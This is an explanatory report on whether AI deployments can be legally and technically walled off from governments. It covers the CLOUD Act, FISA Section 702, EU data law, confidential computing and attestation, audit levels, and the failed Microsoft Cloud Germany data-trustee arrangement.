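# Can AI Deployments Be Verifiably Walled Off from a Government?

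## What would it mean to wall off an AI deployment from a government?

An AI deployment is a trained AI model in use, together with the machines and software that run it, the people who look after them and the records they keep. A company in one country may train a model that runs in a second country's data centre and answers questions from a third country's civil servants, which gives all three governments some means of interfering. For more than a decade, states and companies have tried to arrange foreign-made computing services so that a particular government cannot read what passes through them, change what they do or shut them down. A "wall" is any such arrangement, whether it relies on law, technology or both.

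Governments accept this dependence because few could end it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from the United States or China, and that these two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, the most capable current systems. By their estimate, a state can set up its own machines to run an existing model for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training a rival to the leading models costs billions, and the cost rises every year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an alternative but are somewhat less capable, so a ministry that wants the strongest model usually has to rent it from abroad.

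Suppose an AI deployment involves three states. Ministries in the client state use a frontier model to draft papers, translate documents and write software. The company that owns the model is headquartered in the home state and must obey its law. The data centre is in the host state, whose police can physically reach it. A cloud company, often also from the home state, runs the data centre. In Europe, for example, three non-EU companies hold more than 70 per cent of the cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed EU law.

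Computer scientists already design for the commercial version of this problem, which becomes political when a government stands behind each party. *Tyche* (2025) describes a system for isolating programs from one another on shared machines. Its worked example is a language model running in a public cloud. The user will not show prompts to the cloud company or the model's owner, the owner will not show the model to the user or the cloud company, and the cloud company trusts neither of them.

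### The parts of a deployment

When an official types a request, it travels to the data centre, where the model runs on specialised chips and produces an answer, a step called inference. Inference works directly on the text of the request and on the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that inference therefore needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. So a machine in the host state holds the ministry's request and the weights, the company's most valuable asset, in usable form at the same time.

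| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers; whoever has a copy can run the model | The model company, though the cloud company's machines hold a copy |
| Requests and answers | The ministry's text and the model's replies | The ministry until it presses "send"; after that, whoever runs the machines |
| Serving software | The programs that load the weights and pass requests to the model | The model company or the cloud company |
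| Updates | New versions of the model, the software and the chips' built-in code | The model company, the cloud company and the chip designer, each for its own product |
| Chips | The processors that do the arithmetic | The data-centre operator owns them; the designer, usually American, supplies the code inside them |
| Staff | Administrators, engineers and technicians | The cloud company and its contractors, who may work from other countries |
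| Logs | Records of who asked what and when, and of who touched the system | Whoever runs the serving software and the machines |

The client state initially controls only one of these parts, and it gives up that control with every request. In an ordinary deployment, the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory, as the AI developer Cohere acknowledges in *Security Model*, a description of one of its own products. Cloud companies also have a control plane, a set of administrative interfaces that let staff shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a running service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this control plane typically remains even where the company has barred its staff from customers' data.

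### Reading, altering and stopping

A wall may have to block three acts. The first is reading, which means learning what is in the requests, answers or logs, or copying the weights. The client state worries about its ministries' questions, which could reveal a negotiating position or a weakness in its defences. The model company worries more about the weights, since a host state with a copy could run the model for itself.

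Altering means changing what the model does, whether by replacing the weights, rewriting the standing instructions that the serving software places before every request, or slipping a flaw into an update. A ministry would struggle to notice, because a model's answers to the same question vary anyway. Updates make this a lasting problem. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that even a model that starts out under national control can gradually take on foreign dependencies through continuous updates and links to outside services.

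Stopping a service can mean cutting it off outright, or leaving it running while the supplier withholds security fixes, new versions or replacement chips. A ministry might manage for some months without these. But without security fixes, its software would have known vulnerabilities that others could use to read its data or alter the system.

A deployment can be protected from one of these acts and still be exposed to another. Cohere sells a service that uses confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-protected area designed to keep out the machine's operator. Cohere says that neither its own staff nor the cloud company can read a customer's prompts, but it lists as one remaining risk that the operator can still stop or restart the service.

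In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that a state at the hub of a global network, such as financial messaging or the internet, can watch the traffic (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). Woodward and Rogoyski apply their work to AI, where altering needs a separate category because a model composes the answers that officials then act on. The European Commission's proposed law comes closer to covering all three. It groups the risks of foreign control into misuse such as manipulation and sabotage, access to information, and dependency that a foreign state could exploit through embargoes or sanctions.

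A government can achieve any of the three aims by several routes, though not all of them are equally open to every government. One route is a legal order, in which a state commands a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data or to change or end a service, and the company's own employees carry out the order. In the three-state case, this is the natural route for the home state. The best-known example is the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data from American companies wherever they store it. The host state can also give orders to the data centre's operator and to anyone who works there.

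An intelligence service can gain covert access without jurisdiction, by breaking in over the network, recruiting an administrator or tampering with hardware before delivery. The service may belong to any of the three states or to a fourth outside the arrangement. Defenders rate their security by the attackers they can withstand. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the top two are for systems that can resist theft by attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states.

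The host state, or an army occupying it, is the main party able to use physical force against a deployment. Soldiers or police can cut the power or carry off the machines. This is very effective for stopping a deployment but much less so for reading its data, since seized machines may hold only encrypted data. Cohere concedes, however, that invasive probing of a chip remains a risk even with protected hardware.

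Different defences close different routes. If a company holds no key to its customers' data, a legal order to the company yields little, but that does not help a ministry if the company has to switch off its service. A contract may oblige a supplier to contest an order in court, but it does not prevent a burglary. The claim that a deployment is "walled off" therefore means very little unless it specifies the state, the act and the route.

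### Where the demand came from

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Kerry (2026), who was acting secretary of commerce at the time, recalls the commercial damage in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. A slide about PRISM, a programme that gathered international email traffic, carried the logos of several American internet companies, and the first report wrongly claimed that the NSA was tapping directly into their central servers. The next day President Obama assured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers looked for European data centres and suppliers, and Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a "European internet". American companies began to publish counts of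 the intelligence requests they received, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

In 2013, the demand was mostly to keep governments from reading data. The fear that a government could shut off a service became as prominent in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to temporarily switch off its two most advanced models for all users. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a workshop held that month, reports that reaction abroad centred on an American "kill switch", even though the incident had also highlighted the models' dangerous capabilities.

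Suppliers had been offering several kinds of product to address the older fear. The simplest is data residency, a promise about where data is stored. As *Sovereign AI* observes, a rule that data must stay in the country does not prevent foreign entities from accessing or managing it. Even if the client state insisted on storage inside its own borders, the home state could still order the company's headquarters to hand over the data.

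A data trustee arrangement goes further by putting an independent company, usually a local one, in charge of all access to customers' data. The technology supplier's engineers can then get in only if the trustee lets them. This is meant to make a government order to the supplier fail, because the supplier has no data to hand over.

"Sovereign cloud" is the broadest and loosest term. It refers to a cloud service set up to limit the control of foreign states or companies, and the limits vary considerably. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Why your AI is only as sovereign as your cloud* (2025), France and Germany count a data centre as sovereign only if the law shields it from foreign authorities, while Britain and Italy accept "trustworthy" services with contractual and technical safeguards. The European Commission criticises the tailored versions that cloud companies have launched for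 worried European customers, saying that foreign laws still reach them and that disruption remains possible. Stanford HAI's *The commercial landscape of AI sovereignty offerings*, a survey of products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, finds that they provide more domestic control over machines and data but often change the form of dependence on the seller without ending it.

The European Commission has tried to put the differences on a scale. For a cloud tender launched in October 2025, it scored bidders from level 0 (exclusive foreign control) to level 4 (complete EU control) on eight objectives, including legal exposure, operations and supply chain. A bidder's overall level was its lowest on any objective, which is a sensible way to rate a wall. At level 2, the minimum for that tender, a service would keep running after a break with its foreign technology supplier but would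 lose updates and security patches. According to the guidance to the Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, level 4 is out of reach for now because Europe depends on others for chips and hardware.

### What "verifiably" adds

Even if the wall in the three-state case is real, the client state still has to know that it is, and the evidence can vary greatly in strength. Amazon's Nitro servers, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss, illustrate the whole range. Amazon designed them so that its own staff cannot get into customers' workloads, and its saying so is a promise. It has also written the guarantee into its terms of service, which makes it a contract. An outside firm has reviewed the design, which is an audit. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of what software is running, which is a technical proof.

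A promise holds only if the company is honest and competent enough to keep it. A contract adds a penalty, but only after the harm is done, and a supplier acting under a lawful order from its home government may owe nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski make this point about the June 2026 cut-off, which usually left customers with no contractual remedy.

Audits vary most. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for auditing AI companies' safety and security. At the lowest, auditors work for a few weeks, take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. At the second, they work for months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but can miss whole systems the company has not disclosed. At the third, they have access to everything for years, but their findings still would not satisfy a very sceptical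 party when the stakes are very high. Only the fourth, which the paper calls "treaty-grade", aims to rule out serious deception, using unannounced inspections, several independent teams and destructive testing of sample chips. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, and that the fourth would be feasible in late 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

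The levels were written with safety claims in mind, but a ministry that suspects a foreign intelligence service would find the third level too weak. Existing practice falls well short of even that level. In the European Commission's tender, evaluators worked from bidders' answers and documents and from public information. Under the Commission's proposed law, providers would assess themselves for the lowest of the law's four assurance levels. The other three would require an independent audit, by an auditor the provider chooses.

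Technical proof differs in that the client can repeat it remotely, on every connection if necessary. The usual form is remote attestation. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the hardware, and the ministry's computer compares the measurement with the expected one before it sends anything. The method depends on a root of trust, the component or key on which all later checks rest. Anyone who steals that key can forge the signed result. Attestation also shows only which program is running, so someone must have read that program and concluded that it does not leak data. Cohere admits that outsiders cannot inspect some of the low-level code beneath its service, and customers have to trust the vendors for it.

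Even a perfect attestation describes only the present. It can show the client state that nobody is reading its requests now, but not whether the home state will order a cut-off next month. The best available evidence therefore covers reading and altering, but not stopping. To assess the risk of a cut-off, a ministry has to consider who could order one and what the ministry would still have afterwards, such as a copy of the weights, spare chips and staff who know how to run them.

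### Keeping a state out and letting a state check

Insulating a deployment from a state is a different task from letting that state check it. Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party test another's claim without relying on its word. When a deployment is insulated, the client state tests the claim that the home state cannot get in. But the home state may also have claims to test. It might have allowed the export on condition that the weights stay on certain chips in the host state, or that the ministries do not use the model to develop weapons, and it will want more than the client's assurance that these conditions are being met.

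The two demands can conflict over the same parts of the deployment. An inspector could answer most questions from full logs, but those logs are also what the ministries most want to hide. The conflict is smaller when the inspector's question is narrower. The home state could in principle confirm that one approved version of the model is running on two thousand listed chips without seeing any requests. But a person or a machine would have to examine the requests to confirm that no official has ever asked about nerve agents, and the client state would then want to know exactly what information leaves the building.

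## By what legal routes can a government reach data held abroad?

The easiest way for a supplier's home government to read what a foreign ministry has typed into a model is usually compelled disclosure, a legal order that makes the supplier hand over data. American law matters most because most large suppliers are American. It gives criminal investigators one route and intelligence agencies another, and the two routes reach different data.

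### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

The criminal route took its present form after a dispute over a drug case in which a US judge approved a warrant for data that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused to produce it, and in July 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not require it to. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper defending the later law, reports that some other providers then began to refuse orders for data they stored overseas, even when both the crime and the suspects were American. It adds that the United States also could not obtain such data for foreign police who asked for its help.

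The government appealed to the Supreme Court, but Congress made the case moot before the Court ruled. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 amended the 1986 law to require a provider to produce whatever data is in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States.

An order must still meet several conditions. The company must offer the public a communication service, or computer storage or processing over a network. Cloud companies qualify, and a company that sells access to a language model probably does too, since inference is a kind of processing. An American court must have personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over that particular company. Courts have it over any American company and over foreign companies that do enough business in the country. The company must also have possession, custody or control of the data. To get the content of messages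 or files, investigators need a warrant, which a judge will grant only on probable cause that the data contains evidence of a specific crime.

The last condition protects a ministry quite well, because a prosecutor cannot use a warrant to look for its negotiating position. The 1986 law also deals with stored material. If the serving software deletes each request after answering it, there will be nothing to hand over when a warrant arrives a week later, so the logs are the part of a deployment most exposed under this law.

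A provider has limited means to resist an order. The CLOUD Act created a special motion to quash, which asks the court to cancel or narrow the order. According to datenrecht, a Swiss website on data law, the motion is available only if the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and compliance would break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. In a comity analysis, the judge then weighs the two countries' interests against each other. A government qualifies only by signing an executive agreement with the United States, and datenrecht lists two such agreements, with Britain (in effect since October 2022) and Australia (since January 2024). A supplier to a German or Swiss ministry can still argue comity under ordinary judge-made law, but the court has wide discretion.

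Each government that signs an agreement must lift the legal barriers that stop its companies from answering the other's orders. British police can now send orders directly to an American cloud company instead of asking the US government to obtain the data under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which could take many months. According to the Justice Department, orders under an agreement must concern serious crime, name specific people or accounts and be open to review by a judge or other independent authority. To sign one, Switzerland would have to accept American orders served directly on Swiss providers, and datenrecht reports that the Swiss Bankers Association is sceptical. The EU began talks in 2019 and resumed them in 2023. Salgado (2025), in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, was still urging Congress to see an EU agreement completed.

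### Section 702 and collection without a provider

Foreign ministries have more to fear from the intelligence route. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States and compels providers to help. Each year a special secret court approves the general terms of the collection. The government then sends directives to providers, and the agencies choose individual targets without the court's approval.

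FISA does not require the government to suspect the target of a crime. Its definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that bears on the conduct of American foreign affairs, which covers much of what a foreign ministry might ask a model to draft. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, the prevailing view is that the US constitution's protection against unreasonable searches does not cover foreigners whom the agencies target abroad. Deleting the logs is a weaker defence here, because FISA's definition of a provider covers companies with access to messages in transit as well as in storage.

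NPR's report *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (Michigan Public, 2026) says that U.S. agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year under Section 702, and that, according to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

In 2024 Congress widened the group of companies that must help with surveillance under FISA. Two years earlier a data centre had refused a directive, arguing that it was not an "electronic communication service provider" as FISA defined the term. The surveillance court agreed, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. Congress responded by adding any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Scholars at the University of Cologne, in an opinion for the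 German interior ministry, remarked that on its face the wording covers laundromats, hairdressers and the landlords of office buildings. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, conceded that it was "poorly drafted". A later correction narrowed the provision, but the extent of the change is classified.

In an AI deployment, the new category probably includes companies that never handle a request, such as the owner of the building or a contractor who maintains the servers. A ministry that has studied only the model company and the cloud company may have missed another company that can receive a directive. The United States still needs jurisdiction over that company.

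Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal, but collection continued. Tech Policy Press' *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms* quotes the clause that keeps existing orders and directives in force until their own expiry dates. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. Congress had not renewed the law as of 20 November 2026. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress sits in January, and Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, reports that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to a government funding or defence bill.

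Before the lapse, people disagreed about whether providers would keep complying. Representative Jim Himes told The Washington Times (2026) that no court had ever tested collection under an expired statute. Warner told the same newspaper that providers had warned Congress in 2024 that they would stop complying without the law's protection from liability. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a critic of Section 702, expected resistance to be brief. She told NPR that the surveillance court must rule on a challenge within 30 days and that a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. A foreign ministry would be unwise to treat the lapse as protection, at least before March.

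American law also provides a basis for the covert route described in the previous section. Executive Order 12333, signed by President Reagan in 1981, authorises American agencies to gather intelligence abroad. According to datenrecht's summary of the Cologne opinion, they do this by exploiting security gaps and do not in principle need the server operator's cooperation, and the conditions for such access are not public. If a ministry moves its deployment to a supplier that no American court can reach, the agencies can no longer send it a directive, but they can still try to break in.

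### How far "control" extends

The German interior ministry commissioned the Cologne opinion in March 2025, asking among other things whether an American company could escape US orders by setting up a German subsidiary that runs its cloud in Germany. A redacted version became public that December through a freedom-of-information request.

The scholars concluded that a government's legal reach depends on who controls the data, and that its location hardly matters. American courts define control broadly, so any executive who can arrange for the data to be sent has control of it. If a parent company's managers can tell a German subsidiary to forward a file, a court can order the parent to produce it.

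The scholars also warned that even purely European companies may fall under US jurisdiction. They cited *Plixer v. Scrutinizer*, in which an American court accepted jurisdiction over a German software company that had served about 150 American customers through an English-language website, for roughly $200,000 over several years. But that was a trademark dispute about the company's American business. Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen (2022), in *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities*, a memo by the law firm Greenberg Traurig for the Dutch cybersecurity authority, explain that this kind of jurisdiction covers only claims connected with the company's activities in the United States. The Cologne scholars attach a similar condition. On either account, a few American customers would therefore not give a US court authority over all the data the company holds for a European ministry.

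The most disputed part of the opinion concerns cloud providers that lock themselves out of their customers' data. American procedure requires parties to keep relevant evidence even before a lawsuit begins. The scholars argue that a provider that often receives orders might breach this duty by making its own access impossible, and could face heavy fines or prosecution. They call it "questionable" whether a provider can avoid disclosure this way.

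The risk may not be general. Ramos and colleagues point out that the CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store, and that it may be hard to show that a provider without the keys controls the data. The Justice Department's white paper treats encryption that only the user can undo as an unsolved problem for the police, which suggests that selling it is not already unlawful. The Cologne argument is more plausible where a company removes its access after investigators have started asking for particular data. Encrypted storage offers less protection for AI than for email, because a model has to work on readable text. Unless protected hardware shuts the operator out, the company running the machines controls users' requests while it answers them.

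heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that Anton Carniaux, general counsel of Microsoft France, testified under oath before the French Senate on 10 June 2025. He said he could not guarantee that data from UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools and town halls, would never go to the US government without the French authorities' consent. He explained that Microsoft can reject formally unfounded requests but must comply with valid ones, and that it has to ask the American authorities for permission before it tells the customer. He added that no such transfer had ever happened.

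### How large is the risk in practice?

Published figures give some support to Carniaux's last point. Amazon says that since it began counting in 2020, no request to its cloud business has led it to give the US government content that a company or public body stored outside the United States. This is fair evidence that criminal investigators seldom use the CLOUD Act to obtain foreign organisations' files. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence collection, because US rules allow companies to publish the number of national-security demands only in broad ranges. Customers cannot independently check Amazon's figure.

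Providers contest orders and sometimes win. Microsoft won its case over data held in Ireland in 2016, and the unnamed data centre won in 2022. Both times Congress changed the law soon afterwards, so a court victory is a poor basis for protection that has to last for years.

The Justice Department defends the CLOUD Act mainly by arguing that other countries have similar powers. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which more than 60 countries had joined by 2019, requires each member to be able to compel companies on its territory to hand over data they control, with no exception for data stored abroad. The department lists France, Ireland, Spain and Britain among the countries that claim this power. The EU now has its own version, an e-evidence regulation that since August 2026 has allowed investigators in one member state to order data directly from a provider in another, wherever the data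 is stored. This is a good answer to the complaint that the CLOUD Act is uniquely aggressive, but a ministry still has reason to fear the powers of its provider's home state, even if many other states have the same ones.

heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* cites three European lawyers, Stefan Hessel, Christina Ziegler-Kiefer and Moritz Schneider, who think the alarm has gone too far and argue that organisations can still use Microsoft 365 lawfully. They say an abstract risk from American powers does not make a supplier unreliable unless someone shows that the supplier systematically breaks European law. Their argument concerns compliance with data-protection rules, and a ministry could comply with those rules and still have secret data disclosed to American authorities. The low number of known disclosures is probably enough reassurance for a school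 storing timetables, but a defence ministry is the kind of customer that Section 702 was written to reach.

### European law on the other side

The EU has tried to stop its suppliers from obeying such orders. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's demand for personal data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company may still transfer the data if one of the regulation's other grounds for transfer applies. A company that transfers data unlawfully risks a fine of up to four per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

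Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends the idea to non-personal data, such as technical documents or a ministry's economic statistics. Cloud providers must take technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing such data held in the EU where that would conflict with EU or national law. If no international agreement covers the demand, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system meets certain standards, including that the order be specific and proportionate and that a court can review the provider's objection. The provider may then hand over only the minimum and must normally tell the customer first.

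These rules do not cancel an American order, because the US Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case involving French aircraft makers, that a foreign law against disclosure does not deprive an American court of the power to demand it. The company therefore has to choose which law to break. The risk of a large European fine may lead it to fight harder in court or to design a service in which it holds less data. But if the American order comes with a duty of secrecy, the European regulator may never learn of the disclosure, which weakens the threat of a fine.

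A separate body of EU law governs whether personal data may go to American companies. After the EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, President Biden issued an executive order in October 2022 that limits signals intelligence to listed purposes and requires it to be necessary and proportionate. The order also lets people in approved countries complain and seek review by a new Data Protection Review Court. On that basis, the European Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023.

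Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval. The court dismissed his case in September 2025. It judged the American safeguards as they stood when the Commission approved them, so it did not take into account that in January 2025 President Trump had removed most members of the American board that oversees surveillance and privacy. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The privacy group noyb considers the framework as untenable as its predecessors. Even if the framework survives, it does little for the ministries in the three-state case. It lets individuals complain about how their personal data is handled, and it rests on an executive order that a president can withdraw.

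### Powers to make a company change its product

An order to hand over data fails if the company has none. Some governments can also require a company to build or keep a way to access data.

China's laws are the most broadly worded. Article 7 of its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and security services. The scope of these duties is disputed. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has relied on a legal opinion that Chinese law does not allow the state to make it plant backdoors in its equipment. The opinion may be right about the text, but Chinese courts are under the Communist Party's leadership, and a company has no independent judge before whom it could challenge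 a demand. China also has its own blocking rule, Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, which forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

These duties matter most when a Chinese company runs the service. If a ministry downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, it sends the developer no requests, so the developer has nothing to disclose. The ministry still has to consider whether somebody altered the weights before publishing them.

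Britain's power is narrower and more explicit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can serve a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. That can include removing encryption the company itself applied, where practicable. The minister can serve the notice on companies outside Britain, but a judicial commissioner must approve it. Without permission, the company may not reveal that the notice exists. Amendments made in 2024 let the government require companies to warn it before making product changes that would reduce its access.

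In the best-known case, *The Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups for users anywhere in the world. Apple did not build the access. Two weeks after the report, it withdrew the encryption feature, Advanced Data Protection, from users in Britain, and it challenged the order before the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints. In April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep the basic facts of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order covering only British users' data.

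Apple's customers learned of the order only because someone leaked it. British users lost a protection they had relied on, and the worldwide demand seems to have ended because Apple's home government objected. A company from a less powerful state could not count on such support. A similar order to an AI company might require it to log requests it had promised to delete, or add a hidden copying function to its serving software. In the previous section's terms, the government would be altering the deployment in order to read it.

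American law is less clear on this. Section 702 directives require providers to supply the "facilities" and "assistance" needed for collection, but it has not been publicly settled how much redesign the government can require under those terms. In 2016 the FBI sought a court order to make Apple write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. It dropped the request after finding another way in, before an appeals court could rule.

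### A branch, a subsidiary and a licensee

Suppose the home state in the three-state case is the United States and the client and host states are both in the EU. The American model company could run the deployment in the host state through a branch, a subsidiary, or a license to an independent local company.

An American company's European branch is legally the same company as its headquarters. An American court therefore needs no separate basis for jurisdiction over the branch, and the company holds any data the branch holds. The branch adds no protection of its own, though European law can make compliance costly.

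Suppliers present a subsidiary as a safeguard because it is a separate company under local law. Ramos and colleagues reject this outright, arguing that a European company with an American parent cannot escape the CLOUD Act because the parent has possession or control of its data. The Cologne scholars largely agree. A supplier could try to weaken the parent's control by giving the subsidiary its own directors, local staff and systems that headquarters cannot access. If the staff then refused an instruction to send data, the parent could argue that it had no practical ability to comply. This argument has some merit, but the parent still owns the shares and can normally replace the directors, so a ministry would be relying on an American judge to accept that the parent does not control the subsidiary.

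A licensee offers the best legal protection if it is truly independent. Ramos and colleagues advise that the local company have no corporate tie to a firm with a US presence, or at least none that gives such a firm control over the data. It should also not sell to American customers, and preferably not give US nationals access to the data. An American court would then have great difficulty reaching the licensee itself.

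The United States could still make legal demands of the model company, so the licence terms matter. American courts commonly treat a contractual right to obtain documents as control over them. If the licence lets the model company inspect logs for misuse, a court could order it to exercise that right. Error reports and remote support sessions may also carry fragments of requests back to the United States. The client state would have to remove or narrow such terms, and the model company would then know less about how the ministries use its model.

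| | Branch | Subsidiary | Independent licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a US court reach whoever runs the deployment? | Yes, directly | Through the parent, and sometimes directly | Only if it has enough business in the US |
| Does the American company control the requests and logs? | Yes | Almost certainly | Only what the licence, support or error reports give it |
| Can a Section 702 directive compel help? | Yes | Probably, through the parent | Not from the licensee; possibly from the model company |
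| Could an order to the American company alter the model? | Yes | Yes | Through updates, unless the licensee checks or refuses them |
| Can US agencies still try to break in? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three structures prevents the home state from cutting off updates or forbidding the licence through export controls. The licensee must also hold a working copy of the weights, which the model company may be unwilling to entrust to a business it does not own. As a local company, the licensee must obey the host state's courts and security services. If the ministries belong to a different country, the host state's legal access has replaced the home state's.

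## Why did Microsoft's German data trustee fail?

Microsoft tried a fourth structure in Germany, somewhere between a subsidiary and an independent licensee. Microsoft ran the cloud itself but gave control over access to customers' data to T-Systems, a subsidiary of the German telecoms company Deutsche Telekom. The companies announced Microsoft Cloud Germany on 11 November 2015 and opened it on 21 September 2016. Microsoft stopped taking new customers in August 2018 and closed the service on 29 October 2021. It failed as a business, mainly because isolation made it more expensive and less capable than Microsoft's ordinary European clouds, and too few customers thought the extra protection was worth these drawbacks. No court seems to have ruled on whether the arrangement would have defeated an American order.

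Distrust after the Snowden disclosures had created an opening for such a product. eWeek's *Microsoft Cloud Germany Opens Using Data Trustee Model* (2016) reports that the German government had dropped the American telecoms company Verizon after the NSA scandal, although Verizon insisted that its German subsidiary was a German company that obeyed German law. An independent German company might satisfy the government where an American company's subsidiary had not.

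### How T-Systems controlled access

Microsoft Cloud Germany was a separate copy of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in two data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. A dedicated line leased from a German provider connected them, to keep traffic inside Germany. A Microsoft employee who had spent six months helping to build the system described it in a blog post in late 2015. The German copy shared only a small index with the rest of Azure. The index listed customers' internet domains but no users or passwords. If someone entered an email address on Microsoft's login page and the index showed that its domain belonged to a German customer, Microsoft redirected the browser to a German data centre before the user typed a password.

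Microsoft's engineers had no standing access to customers' data. To investigate a fault, an engineer had to ask T-Systems for access and give an operational reason, such as a support call or an outage. T-Systems checked the request, opened only the affected service, and watched the engineer work. Access expired automatically after a limited time, and the system recorded the process in a log that Microsoft could not reach. Customers could also grant Microsoft access to their data themselves. T-Systems approved and escorted every visitor to the data centers.

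To protect encrypted connections, Microsoft also gave up the power to issue its own digital certificates in Germany. A cloud service uses a certificate to prove its identity to other machines, so a company that can issue its own could set up an impostor machine and have data sent to it. In Germany, an outside authority had to approve each new certificate. Microsoft (2016) named the issuer as D-Trust, which belongs to the same group as the company that prints German passports.

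According to Deutsche Telekom (2015), each customer signed a contract with Microsoft and an amendment that appointed T-Systems as trustee. The American law professor Paul Schwartz, whose research Microsoft helped fund, explains in *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (2018) that separate contracts bound all three parties to one another, so T-Systems owed its duties directly to the customer. T-Systems, not Microsoft, was to answer any demand for data from a government or a private litigant.

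Customers could check little of this themselves. They relied on T-Systems' contractual promises and, from August 2017, an auditor's attestation under C5, the German government's catalogue of security requirements for cloud services. They also had to trust T-Systems' staff to notice if a supervised engineer did something improper, which is hard for anyone who knows the system less well than the engineer.

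### What Microsoft kept

Cherry (2015) noted in *Data Trustees May Address Customers' Privacy Concerns* that Microsoft would build, pay for and operate the data centres. Most importantly, Microsoft also supplied the software and its updates. Schwartz's list of T-Systems' other duties includes managing incidents, the network, the data centres and risk, but not reviewing Microsoft's code. T-Systems decided which engineers could enter, but Azure's permission system enforced those decisions.

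An update was therefore a possible way round the trustee. Nextcloud, which sells competing software, calls the arrangement a "clever hack" in *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction*, but points out that a foreign government could perhaps compel Microsoft to build in a back door. The altered software would still have had to get the data out over a network that T-Systems managed, which is much harder than serving a warrant on a company that can copy the files itself. The trustee therefore blocked the easiest route, but the customer still relied on Microsoft's code.

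Schwartz makes the stronger claim that Microsoft was technically unable to read the data because it was encrypted and only T-Systems held the keys. The evidence for this is thin. He cites a general Microsoft page about encryption and a Microsoft datasheet stating that T-Systems controls "physical and logical access". The Microsoft employee's blog post also uses "keys" to mean control over buildings and permissions. Disk encryption for virtual machines became generally available in the German cloud only in July 2017. In any case, Azure had to decrypt data to process it, so the protection probably depended more on permissions and supervision than on encryption.

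A trustee for an AI deployment would have the same problem, but worse. The model company would regularly send new weights as well as new software, and a trustee cannot read weights line by line as it might read code. If the trustee held back each version for testing, the ministry would be using an older model than everyone else.

### Prices, missing features and losses

The service attracted some of the customers Microsoft had designed it for. The Hamburg Port Authority signed up because the German cloud met its compliance rules. An IT supplier to the state of Saxony-Anhalt used it for applications for refugee aid and a public-service hotline. A freight-tracking company and a publisher of workplace software also joined at the start.

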